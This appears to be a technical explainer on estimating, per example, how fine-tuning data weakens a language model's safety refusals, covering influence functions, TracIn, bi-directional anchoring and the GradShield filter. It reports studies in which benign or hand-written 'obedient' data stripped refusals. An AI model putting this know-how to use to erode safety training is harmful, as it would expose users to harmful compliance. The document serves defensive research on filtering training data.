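# Scoring individual fine-tuning examples for the damage they do to a language model's safety

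## Why harmless-looking training data can weaken safety, and what a score per example measures

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights, which developers set by training the model, usually in stages. The first stage uses an enormous body of text and produces a model that can continue almost any passage. Further training turns it into an assistant that follows instructions but refuses some, such as requests for help with fraud or malware. Companies and individuals who want the assistant for a particular job often fine-tune it, which means training it further on a few hundred or a few thousand examples of that job.

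Fine-tuning can undo part of the safety training. Since 2023, researchers have repeatedly found that a model fine-tuned on ordinary, harmless questions and answers may start to comply with harmful requests it used to refuse. Some examples do more of this damage than others, and a risk score is meant to identify them. Most methods calculate the score by working out how training on the example would change the model's parameters.

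### Fine-tuning, refusals and gradients

A fine-tuning example is one prompt paired with the response the developer wants. Supervised fine-tuning makes that response more probable by lowering its loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives it. A response with a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, and one with a probability of one in a hundred has a loss of 4.6.

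To lower the loss, the training program needs to know which way to move each parameter. The gradient supplies this. It is a list with one number per parameter, saying how the loss on an example changes as that parameter changes. If the entry for some parameter is 2, raising the parameter by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.02. The program therefore moves every parameter a little way against its gradient entry. Write θ for the parameters, g(z) for the gradient on example z, and η for the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step:

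θ' = θ − η g(z)

The change −η g(z) is the update that example z induces. In practice, training averages the gradients of a batch of examples before each step and makes one or more passes, called epochs, through the whole dataset.

Developers teach a model to refuse by training it on harmful prompts paired with refusals. They commonly follow this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which favours the kinds of answer that human raters prefer. This training makes refusals more probable by adjusting the same parameters that the rest of the model's behaviour depends on. Later training on cooking questions changes those parameters too, and the loss on a cooking question does not penalise a change in how the model handles a request for malware.

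Full fine-tuning updates all the model's weights, which takes a great deal of memory. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper way, low-rank adaptation, which is now very common. Each layer of the network multiplies its input by one or more weight matrices. LoRA leaves such a matrix W fixed, trains two thin matrices B and A, and uses their product as a correction:

W' = W + (α/r)BA

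Here r, the rank, is the number of columns in B and of rows in A, and α is a constant that scales the correction. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With r = 16, B and A together hold 131,072, less than 1% as many. B starts at zero, so the correction is zero and the model begins training unchanged. BA can change W along only r independent directions, so an example may not do the same damage under LoRA as under full fine-tuning.

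### How much safety is lost

Researchers usually measure the damage by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test prompts that get a response a judge labels harmful. The judge is normally another language model. If 33 of 330 harmful prompts get a harmful response, the ASR is 10%. A lower ASR means a safer model, and safety degradation means that the model complies with harmful prompts more often after fine-tuning than before.

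Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) were the first to demonstrate this with everyday data, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's service, and Meta's open model Llama-2-7b-Chat for one epoch on each of two public instruction sets, Stanford's Alpaca and Databricks's Dolly. They then tested the models on 330 harmful instructions from categories that Meta and OpenAI prohibit, and had GPT-4 rate each response from 1 to 5, counting only the 5s as harmful. Both models became less safe after training on either dataset, even though nobody had intended harm. The loss was much smaller than with openly harmful data, where 100 examples raised the share of harmful responses to 91.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 80.0% for Llama-2-7b-Chat.

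Those models are old now, but Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found the same effect in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with as few as 100 examples, which is 25 update steps at their settings.

| Study | Model | Training | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca, one epoch | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly, one epoch | 4.5% | 23.9% |
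| Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca, one epoch | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly, one epoch | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 100 Alpaca examples, full | 6.2% | 75.4% |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 100 Dolly examples, full | 6.2% | 66.9% |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 100 Alpaca examples, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% |
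| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5,000 Alpaca examples, LoRA | 6.2% | 44.8% |
| Guo and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 100 Alpaca examples, full | 7.3% | 63.6% |

The 75.4% calls for some caution, because full fine-tuning at these settings also damaged the model's general abilities. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing earns 25%, fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000. A developer would notice that drop, so the LoRA run on 5,000 examples seems more worrying. The model still scored 65.3% on MMLU, but it went from complying with about one in sixteen harmful requests to nearly one in two.

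Comparing success rates down a column of such a table is risky. In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) trained Llama-2-7b-Chat on 100 openly harmful examples and scored the same responses in two ways. The ASR was 95.3% when every response without a refusal phrase counted as a success, but 65.8% when only responses that a GPT-3.5 judge gave its top rating counted. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published conclusions rest on comparing success rates that measure different things. The safe comparison is between two models that one team tested with the same prompts and the same judge.

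Ordinary data does not always do harm. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models with LoRA and checked that each had learned its task. Harmfulness often rose in the first epoch or two and then fell. Qwen-3-4B was unusually unsafe to begin with, and its harmfulness fell from 27.0% to 8.5% after training on school mathematics. After training on the same problems, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than the original model on one set of harmful prompts and less safe on another. Models trained to answer multiple-choice questions replied to harmful prompts with a single letter, and the judge labelled many of these letters unsafe, so some of the worst figures did not measure safety.

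Fine-tuning on similar data in different languages can also lead to different safety outcomes, according to *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026), which covers hundreds of fine-tuned models.

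## Why harmless-looking training data can weaken safety, and what a score per example measures

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights, which developers set by training the model, usually in stages. The first stage uses an enormous body of text and produces a model that can continue almost any passage. Further training turns it into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some, such as requests for help with fraud or malware. Companies and individuals who want the assistant for a particular job often add another stage, called fine-tuning, which trains it on a few hundred or a few thousand examples of that job.

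Fine-tuning can undo part of a model's safety training. Since 2023, researchers have repeatedly found that a model fine-tuned on ordinary, harmless questions and answers may start to comply with harmful requests it used to refuse. Some examples do more of this damage than others, and a risk score is an attempt to identify them. Most methods calculate the score from how training on the example would change the model's parameters.

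### Fine-tuning, refusals and gradients

A fine-tuning example pairs one prompt with the response the developer wants. Supervised fine-tuning makes that response more probable by lowering the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the response. A response with a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, and one with a probability of one in a hundred has a loss of 4.6.

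To lower the loss, the training program needs to know which way to move each parameter. The gradient supplies this. It is a list with one number per parameter, saying how the loss on an example changes as that parameter changes. If the entry for some parameter is 2, raising the parameter by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.02. The program therefore moves every parameter a little way against its gradient entry. Write θ for the parameters, g(z) for the gradient on example z, and η for the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step:

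θ' = θ − η g(z)

The change −η g(z) is the update that example z induces. Real training averages the gradients of a batch of examples before each step and makes one or more passes, called epochs, through the whole dataset.

Developers teach a model to refuse by training it on harmful prompts paired with refusals. They commonly follow this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which favours the kinds of answer that human raters prefer. This training makes refusals to harmful prompts more probable, but those refusals depend on the same parameters as everything else the model does. Later training on cooking questions changes those parameters too, and the loss on those questions doesn't penalise changes in how the model handles a request for malware.

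Full fine-tuning updates all the model's weights, which takes a great deal of memory. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper way, low-rank adaptation. Each layer of the network multiplies its input by weight matrices. LoRA leaves such a matrix W fixed, trains two thin matrices B and A, and uses their product as a correction:

W' = W + (α/r)BA

Here the rank r is the number of columns in B and rows in A, and α is a constant that scales the correction. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With r = 16, B and A together hold 131,072, less than 1% as many. B starts at zero, so the correction is zero and the model begins training unchanged. BA can change W along only r independent directions, so an example may do a different amount of damage under LoRA than under full fine-tuning.

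### How much safety is lost

Safety degradation is a rise, after fine-tuning, in how often a model complies with harmful requests it used to refuse. The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test prompts to which the model gives a response that a judge, normally another language model, labels harmful. A lower ASR means a safer model. If 33 of 330 harmful prompts get a harmful response, the ASR is 10%.

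In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) first showed that fine-tuning on everyday data can weaken a model's safety. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's service, and Meta's open model Llama-2-7b-Chat for one epoch on each of two public instruction datasets, Stanford's Alpaca and Databricks' Dolly. They tested the models on 330 harmful instructions covering uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. GPT-4 rated each response from 1 to 5, and only 5s counted as harmful. The share of harmful responses rose in all four cases. The rise was much smaller than with openly harmful data (100 such examples brought the share to 91.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 80.0% for Llama-2-7b-Chat), but a developer with no bad intentions could cause it.

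The effect also occurs in newer models. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found it in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with as few as 100 examples, which is 25 update steps at the paper's settings for full fine-tuning.

| Study | Model | Training | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca, one epoch | 5.5% | 31.8% |
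| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly, one epoch | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca, one epoch | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly, one epoch | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 100 Alpaca examples, full | 6.2% | 75.4% |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 100 Dolly examples, full | 6.2% | 66.9% |
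| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 100 Alpaca examples, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5,000 Alpaca examples, LoRA | 6.2% | 44.8% |
| Guo and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 100 Alpaca examples, full | 7.3% | 63.6% |

The 75.4% should be treated with some caution, because full fine-tuning at these settings also damaged the model's general abilities. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing earns 25%, fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000. A developer would notice that drop. The LoRA run on 5,000 examples seems more worrying, because the model still looked healthy, with an MMLU score of 65.3%, while its compliance with harmful requests rose from about one in sixteen to nearly one in two.

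Comparing the two studies in the table is risky because the attack success rate (ASR) depends on how responses are scored. In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) trained Llama-2-7b-Chat on 100 openly harmful examples and scored harmful compliance in two ways. The ASR was 95.3% when every response without a refusal phrase counted as a success, but 65.8% when only responses that a GPT-3.5 judge rated at the top of its scale counted. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many published conclusions rest on success rates that can't be meaningfully compared. A before-and-after difference measured with the same prompts and the same judge is more reliable.

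Ordinary data does not always make a model less safe. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models with LoRA and tracked whether each was learning its task. Harmfulness generally rose in the first epoch or two and then came back down. Qwen-3-4B was unusually unsafe to begin with, and its harmfulness fell from 27.0% to 8.5% after training on school mathematics. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same problems, became safer than the original model on one set of harmful prompts and less safe on another. Some of the worst figures had little to do with safety, because models trained on multiple-choice questions replied to harmful prompts with a single letter and the judge labelled many of these replies unsafe.

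*The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that, across hundreds of fine-tuned models, the effect of similar data on safety also depended on the languages used for training and testing. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) trained a model of 3.35 billion parameters on 1,800 harmless examples in English, Korean and Chinese. An automatic judge flagged 5.2% of the model's answers to harmful prompts in Korean before this training and 17.9% after it, with no detectable change in English. Three native Korean readers, who did not know which model had written each answer, each found a rise too, about 40% to 75% as large as the judge's.

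### Why reading the text is not enough

Content filters can miss training examples that weaken safety. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, point out that standard filters are designed to flag clearly harmful content and have no means of detecting benign examples that do this damage. A filter is right to pass an answer about healthy breakfasts as harmless, even if training on that answer weakens safety. Qi and colleagues hand-wrote ten examples about an "absolutely obedient" assistant, and none of the moderation tools they tried flagged them. Fine-tuning on these examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 0% to 87.3%.

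The damage depends on the model as well as the text. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) kept the questions in Alpaca and Dolly, replaced the answers with ones generated by the small model Llama-3.2-1B, and fine-tuned that same model on the result. It was far less harmful than after training on the original answers, and after one epoch on the Dolly questions it was slightly safer than before fine-tuning. The questions, and so the topics, were identical, and Fraser and colleagues attributed the difference to how new the content was to the model. This is plausible because a model already assigns high probability to its own answers, so training on them changes it little. The same answer may be familiar to one model and new to another, which a filter that reads only the text can't detect, whereas a gradient depends on both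 the text and the model.

### The exact answer, and why it is out of reach

In principle there is a clean definition of how much harm one example does. Train the model on the whole dataset D and measure its ASR. Then start again, train on D without example z, and measure again. The leave-one-out effect of z is the difference:

ASR(trained on D) − ASR(trained on D without z)

If it is positive, the example made the model less safe.

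Koh and Liang posed the same counterfactual for a model's predictions in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), and called retraining for every removed point "prohibitively slow". Fraser and colleagues used versions of Alpaca and Dolly with 14,624 examples each. Scoring every example in one of these datasets by retraining would take 14,625 runs, one on the full dataset and one with each example left out. At an hour per run on a single machine, that would take 20 months.

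Even with a much larger computer, random variation between training runs would obscure the effect of a single example. A number called the random seed determines the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on Dolly with five different seeds, the share of harmful requests it fulfilled after four epochs ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. Suppose fine-tuning raises that share by 30 percentage points and all 14,624 examples contribute equally. Each example then adds about 0.002 points. The researchers' test had 440 prompts, so one changed answer moves the result by 0.23 points, about a hundred times as much, and changing the seed moved it by up to nine points. Detecting a single example's effect would take an impractical number of repeated runs.

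What people compute instead is an influence estimate, an approximation of the leave-one-out effect that avoids retraining.

### The first-order shortcut

The shortcut first replaces the ASR with the model's loss on a chosen test answer. The ASR changes only when an answer flips between refusal and compliance, so it has no useful gradient, while the loss is smoother and does have one. Let t be a harmful prompt together with a harmful answer, and let L(t; θ) be the model's loss on it. If training lowers this loss, the harmful answer has become more probable.

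For a small change in the parameters, the loss on t changes by roughly its slope times the distance moved. This is the first-order Taylor approximation:

L(t; θ') ≈ L(t; θ) + g(t)·(θ' − θ)

The dot stands for multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. One training step on z moves the parameters by −η g(z). Putting that in for θ' − θ gives

L(t; θ') − L(t; θ) ≈ −η g(z)·g(t)

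A toy model has two parameters, with η = 0.1, g(z) = (2, −1) and g(t) = (1, 0). The step on z moves the parameters by (−0.2, +0.1). The dot product is 2×1 + (−1)×0 = 2, so the loss on the harmful answer falls by 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, and the answer's probability rises by about 22%. An example with gradient (−1, 3) would raise the loss by 0.1 and make the harmful answer less likely. One with gradient (0, 5) would move the model further than either of the others but leave the loss unchanged, because its gradient is perpendicular to g(t).

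The formula takes much less compute than the exact method, which needs a training run for each example. It needs only one gradient for each training example and one for each test answer, all computed on the starting model.

He and colleagues wrote out this derivation for a chat model and harmful answers, but they caution that lowering the loss on a few harmful answers may not correspond to raising the ASR. A model can assign slightly more probability to one particular harmful text and still refuse every time. The approximation also treats the slope as constant. If the slope of the loss on t flattens as the first parameter moves (with a second derivative of 1, say), the fall in the example above is 0.18 instead of 0.2. The error is small for one step, but a fine-tuning run takes many steps, and by the end the gradients of both z and t have changed.

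### Adding curvature, or following the training run

The two best-known influence estimates handle these errors differently. Koh and Liang revived influence functions, a tool from statistics, which start at the end of training. They ask how the finished model would change if example z counted for slightly more in the training loss. The answer for the loss on t is

−g(t)·H⁻¹g(z)

where H, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives of the training loss. It records how strongly the rest of the data resists movement in each direction, and multiplying by its inverse shrinks the estimate where resistance is high. In the toy model, suppose H has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then H⁻¹g(z) = (0.5, −1), and the dot product with g(t) drops from 2 to 0.5. With 1,000 training examples, removing z would raise the loss on t by about 0.5/1,000, or 0.0005.

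The Hessian correction can change whether a training example appears helpful or harmful, as well as the size of its estimated effect. In a test on telling handwritten 1s from 7s, Koh and Liang found that without the Hessian, every training image with the same label as the test image appeared helpful, when many were harmful. They also checked their estimates by retraining a simple digit classifier without each of the 500 most influential images, a check that is impossible for a large language model. The estimates closely matched the actual changes in loss.

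The theory behind this assumes that training has reached the single lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss. One epoch of fine-tuning does not bring a language model close to such a point. For a model with 8 billion parameters, H would also have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries. Koh and Liang avoid writing out H by computing only its products with particular vectors, but those products still take extra computation.

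TracIn, from Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, drops the Hessian and goes back to the first-order formula, applied again and again along the training run. Ideally it would add up the effect of z at every step that used z. In practice it uses checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training:

TracIn(z, t) = Σ ηᵢ gᵢ(z)·gᵢ(t)

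The sum is over the checkpoints, where ηᵢ is the learning rate and gᵢ the gradients at checkpoint i. If the dot product is 2 at one checkpoint and −0.5 at a later one, and the learning rate is 0.1 at both, the score is 0.15. A positive score means that z lowered the loss on t, and a negative score means that z raised it. Garima and colleagues call an example with a positive score a proponent of t and one with a negative score an opponent. When t is a harmful answer, the proponents are the examples to worry about.

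On a digit classifier with 240,000 parameters, the first-order estimate for each training step had a correlation of 0.978 with the real change in loss. That is encouraging, but the model was tiny compared with language models, and the team had chosen low learning rates to reduce noise, which also suits a first-order formula. The ideal version assumes plain gradient descent on one example at a time, which *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) describes as unrealistic in practice. Qi and colleagues, for example, trained Llama-2 with AdamW, which rescales the gradient before each step, so the real update no longer points exactly along −g(z). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that using only selected checkpoints may reduce accuracy.

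TracIn also measures something slightly different from the leave-one-out effect. If a dataset contains two copies of a damaging example, removing either one changes almost nothing, so both have a leave-one-out effect near zero. TracIn attributes part of the damage to each copy, which is arguably better for screening data. Garima and colleagues note that the formula can also be applied to an example the model has never trained on, to estimate what would have happened if the model had trained on it at those checkpoints. A developer can therefore score data before using it.

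### Separation, severity and transfer

Each of these formulas gives every example a number. Whether that number is useful for safety depends on the answers to three empirical questions.

One is separation, which is whether high-scoring examples do more damage than low-scoring ones. Since nobody can measure the damage done by a single example, researchers test this on groups. They train one copy of the model on the highest-scoring examples and another on the lowest-scoring, then compare the ASRs.

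A score can rank examples correctly without measuring severity, meaning how much damage they do. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful training data. The attack success rate (ASR) was 52.7%, against 76.2% for a random 100. The ranking was therefore informative, but even the lowest-ranked examples badly weakened the model's refusals. A developer who deletes the highest-ranked examples also needs to know how much the rest will weaken safety.

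A gradient is specific to one model at one point in training, and computing it requires access to the weights. Scoring a dataset once, on a small model with LoRA, and reusing the scores for larger models and full fine-tuning would take far less compute. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that scores from its method, SQSD, do transfer in these ways. LoRA and full fine-tuning can affect safety very differently. With 100 Alpaca examples, the Llama model that Guo and colleagues tested ended at an ASR of 2.4% under LoRA and 75.4% under full fine-tuning.

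## Comparing an example's gradient with harmful answers and refusals

The first-order formula predicts how one training step on an example changes the loss on a test answer. To turn it into a safety score, a developer has to choose the test answers. He et al. chose two sets, harmful answers and refusals of the same requests, and scored each training example by the difference between its effects on the two. They called the method bi-directional anchoring. Later gradient scores either build on it or are alternatives to it. GradShield, a filter from 2026, uses almost the same formula with one-word test answers.

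### Bi-directional anchoring, step by step

The method of He et al. starts from ten harmful requests, all about illegal activities. They paired each request with a harmful answer and with refusals from an already safe model. Some refusals use a stock phrase, and others explain why the model won't help. The harmful answers and the refusals are the reference answers.

The next step is to compute the gradient of the loss on every reference answer, using the model as it stands before fine-tuning. Averaging the gradients of the harmful answers gives one list of numbers, g_harm, and averaging those of the refusals gives another, g_safe. Each training example z then gets the score

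score(z) = ⟨g(z), g_harm⟩ − ⟨g(z), g_safe⟩

where the angle brackets are another way of writing the dot product. Averaging first keeps the cost down, because each training example needs only two dot products however many reference answers there are.

The first term is large when a step on z makes the harmful answers more probable, and the second when it makes the refusals more probable. Since the loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, the first term minus the second measures how fast training on z raises the ratio of the harmful answer's probability to the refusal's. This ratio is a better guide to compliance than the harmful answer's probability alone, because many kinds of training could make both answers more likely.

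Suppose a model has two parameters, with g_harm = (2, 1) and g_safe = (2, −1), and three training examples each have a gradient of length 1.

| Example | Gradient | Dot product with g_harm | Dot product with g_safe | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| C | (−0.71, 0.71) | −0.71 | −2.13 | 1.42 |

Example A raises the probability of the harmful answer and the refusal equally, so it doesn't change the balance between them. Example C lowers both but lowers the refusal more, which shifts the model towards compliance. A developer who looked only at the harmful answers would wrongly rank A as the most dangerous and C as the safest.

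He and colleagues made two adjustments to the gradients. One was to compute the loss over only the first ten tokens (words or pieces of words) of each response. The opening of a response usually determines whether the model refuses, and they found that gradients from those tokens were more informative.

The other adjustment was to divide each gradient by its norm before taking dot products. With raw gradients, the method favoured short responses, a bias Wang and colleagues also found when building SQSD. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) provide independent support for this choice in *DATE-LM*, a benchmark of methods that trace a model's behaviour to its training data. They found that similarity measures that ignore the gradient's norm consistently beat raw dot products at finding unsafe training examples.

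### Training on the top 100

To test the ranking, He and colleagues removed openly harmful prompts and safety-related refusals from Alpaca and Dolly by keyword, then scored the remaining examples. They fully fine-tuned separate copies of Llama-2-7b-Chat on the 100 highest-scoring examples, 100 random examples and the 100 lowest-scoring examples, each for five epochs (25 update steps). They then gave each model 520 harmful prompts and scored the responses with a GPT-3.5 judge, the stricter of their two scoring methods. The original model had an ASR of 0% by this measure. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over five runs.

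| Training data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0% ± 8.6 | 8.2% ± 5.0 |
| Top 100, harmful answers and refusals | 66.5% ± 5.5 | 53.3% ± 17.4 |
| Bottom 100, harmful answers and refusals | 3.8% ± 1.3 | 17.5% ± 12.0 |
| Top 100, harmful answers only | 46.6% ± 17.2 | 4.9% ± 1.2 |
| Bottom 100, harmful answers only | 53.1% ± 10.5 | 47.9% ± 16.1 |
| Whole dataset, one epoch | 34.6% ± 9.2 | 44.8% ± 8.2 |

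The top 100 Alpaca examples by gradient score did about as much damage as 100 openly harmful ones (66.5% against 65.8%), even though nothing was visibly wrong with them. Many were lists or arithmetic. The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, over 70%, but this comes from a companion method that compares activations instead of gradients. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, mistakenly attribute the higher figure to the gradient score.

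The refusals are essential. With harmful answers as the only reference, the 100 lowest-ranked examples were at least as damaging as the 100 highest-ranked on Alpaca, and about ten times as damaging on Dolly. He et al. suspected a confounding factor that similarity to harmful answers doesn't capture. Examples like C in the toy model would produce this pattern, though nobody has shown that they are the cause.

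Even with both references, the score is less convincing at identifying the safest examples than the most damaging ones. Fine-tuning on the 100 lowest-scoring Dolly examples gave a higher ASR than fine-tuning on 100 random ones. The difference may be chance, because results varied widely between runs, but it gives no reason to think the score had found Dolly's safest examples.

The choice of reference answers also matters a good deal. In a separate comparison, cutting the harmful references from ten to five lowered the ASR of the top 100 from 54.8% to 17.1%, while using five response tokens instead of ten lowered it only to 44.8%. When He and colleagues took their references from hate speech instead of illegal activities, the top 100 still gave a higher ASR than the bottom 100 (40.2% versus 11.1%), but the gap was less than half as large as in the Alpaca result.

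The method is also limited because it scores each example alone, at the very start of training. High-scoring examples did much less harm in batches of 50 than in batches of 10 or 20. He and colleagues suggested using checkpoints from later in the run, as TracIn does. In later comparisons, their method has performed worse than other scores and filters. Wang and colleagues, for example, found that damage fell steadily from the highest-scoring group to the lowest in only one of six settings.

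### GradShield's one-word references

*GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is designed for a company that fine-tunes its model on data that customers upload. The company doesn't know what is in the data and wants to return a model that is useful and safe. GradShield scores the customer's examples, removes the worst and trains on the rest.

Its score needs a measure of safety that has a gradient, which the ASR does not. Hu and colleagues take one harmful prompt and look at the model's logits for the first word of its response. A logit is the raw number that a model assigns to each possible next token before converting these numbers into probabilities. Their stand-in for safety is

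S = logit("I") − logit("Sure")

A refusal often begins with "I", as in "I cannot", and compliance often begins with "Sure". S is the logit of "I" minus the logit of "Sure", which equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If "I" has a probability of 0.9 and "Sure" has 0.001, S is the logarithm of 900, or about 6.8.

Hu and colleagues chose these words after watching three models during harmful fine-tuning. At the start, "I" was the most likely first word on every harmful prompt for Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and on about 85% of them for Qwen2.5-7B. "Sure" then replaced it almost completely, within 10 to 15 steps for the two newer models and 20 to 25 for Llama-2. S began to fall at about the time the ASR began to rise.

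Write u(z) for the gradient on example z after the training program has rescaled it, so that the actual step is −η u(z). GradShield's score is

score(z) = u(z)·∇S

where ∇S is the gradient of S. The sign can look backwards, because a high score means danger although S measures safety. The reason is that training moves the parameters against u(z). One step on z changes S by about −η u(z)·∇S, so a positive score means that S falls. If the score is 3 and η is 0.1, S drops by 0.3, and "I" loses about a quarter of its lead over "Sure" when that lead is expressed as a ratio.

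GradShield's formula is very close to bi-directional anchoring. S is exactly the loss on the one-word answer "Sure" minus the loss on the one-word answer "I", so ∇S is the gradient for "Sure" minus the gradient for "I". Substituting that into the formula gives the dot product with a harmful reference minus the dot product with a refusal, for a single prompt and a single word. The remaining differences are in how the two methods treat the training example. GradShield uses the rescaled update without dividing by its length, and its formula uses the ordinary fine-tuning loss with no ten-token limit.

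Judging a whole dataset from two words on one prompt may be unreliable, so Hu and colleagues scored 500 examples, 100 from each of five datasets, with ten different harmful prompts. The scores from a single prompt had a correlation of 0.92 with the average over the other nine. This is reassuring, but three of the datasets were harmful and two were benign, and any prompt that distinguished the two kinds would produce a high correlation. The result doesn't show whether two prompts would rank the examples within a benign dataset in the same order.

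The other check was an attempt to fool the score by rewriting every harmful training answer to begin "I can help with this", so that training on it would directly raise the logit of "I". The fine-tuned model's attack success rate was 100% without a defence and 7% with GradShield, so the score was picking up more than the first word of the training answer.

The score depends on starting from a safe model. When Hu and colleagues computed it on a model that had already been trained on harmful data, the scores no longer distinguished harmful examples from benign ones, and models trained on the filtered data became harmful.

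### What the theorem covers

GradShield comes with a proof that its score approximates a leave-one-out effect. Hu and colleagues measure the effect in average safety instead of ASR and reverse the subtraction, so a positive value again means that z does harm. Their theorem is

leave-one-out effect = η × average of u(z)·∇S + O(nη²)

where n is the number of training steps. The average runs over harmful test prompts and over all the parameter settings that the model might pass through during fine-tuning. The last term means that the error is at most some constant times nη².

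The theorem assumes that S has a gradient with respect to the weights, that the learning rate is constant and small, and that the size of u has an upper limit. For simplicity the proof takes one example at a time and one pass through the data. It compares two training runs that are identical except that one of them includes z at a random position:

1. Before z appears, the two runs are the same, so the difference in safety is zero.
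2. The step on z moves one run by −η u(z). This changes S by −η u(z)·∇S, with an error of order η² because S is slightly curved.
3. From then on the two runs have slightly different parameters, by an amount of order η. Each later step is itself of order η, so its effect on S differs between the runs by order η².
4. There are at most n later steps, so these differences add up to order nη².

Since the main term is proportional to η, the error relative to it is proportional to nη. GradShield's main experiments used 1,100 training examples, a batch size of 8 and three epochs, or about 414 steps. With η = 0.0001, nη is about 0.04. If the unknown constant is about as large as the average dot product, the error is only around 4% of the main term. Some experiments used five epochs and a learning rate three times as high, which makes nη about 0.2.

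But there is no reason to expect the constant to be that small. It depends on how sharply the gradients change as the parameters move, and Hu and colleagues don't estimate it. Step 3 also assumes that a small change in the parameters makes only a small change in u and ∇S. The theorem leaves this assumption out, and a limit on the size of u does not guarantee it. The model's behaviour isn't roughly constant over the run either, since Llama-3.1-8B can switch from "I" to "Sure" within 15 steps.

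The score that GradShield uses also departs from the theorem. It uses the gradients at the starting model instead of the average over the whole run, and one prompt instead of the average over prompts. The evidence for these substitutions is that the filter works in experiments.

Using the starting model may even be an advantage. When a dataset has more harmful examples than are needed to destroy the model's refusals, each has a leave-one-out effect near zero, as duplicated examples do. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their definition makes sense only before the model loses its refusals, but a score computed on the starting model can still flag every harmful example.

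### Fitting and searching for the threshold

Scores rank the examples, but a filter also needs a threshold for removing them. GradShield first fine-tunes the model on everything the customer sent and tests its safety. If the model passes, the company returns it without computing any scores, so the defence should add almost no computation for most honest customers.

If the model fails, GradShield computes the scores, which takes about as long as one epoch of training. It then fits the scores with a single bell curve and with a mixture of two, the shape one would expect if the dataset contained a benign group and a harmful group. It uses the mixture only if the mixture fits better by a set margin. In that case, it assigns each example to one of the two groups and places the threshold at the highest score in the lower group. Otherwise, the threshold is the mean plus two standard deviations,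 which removes about 2.3% of the data, or 25 examples out of 1,100, if the scores follow a bell curve.

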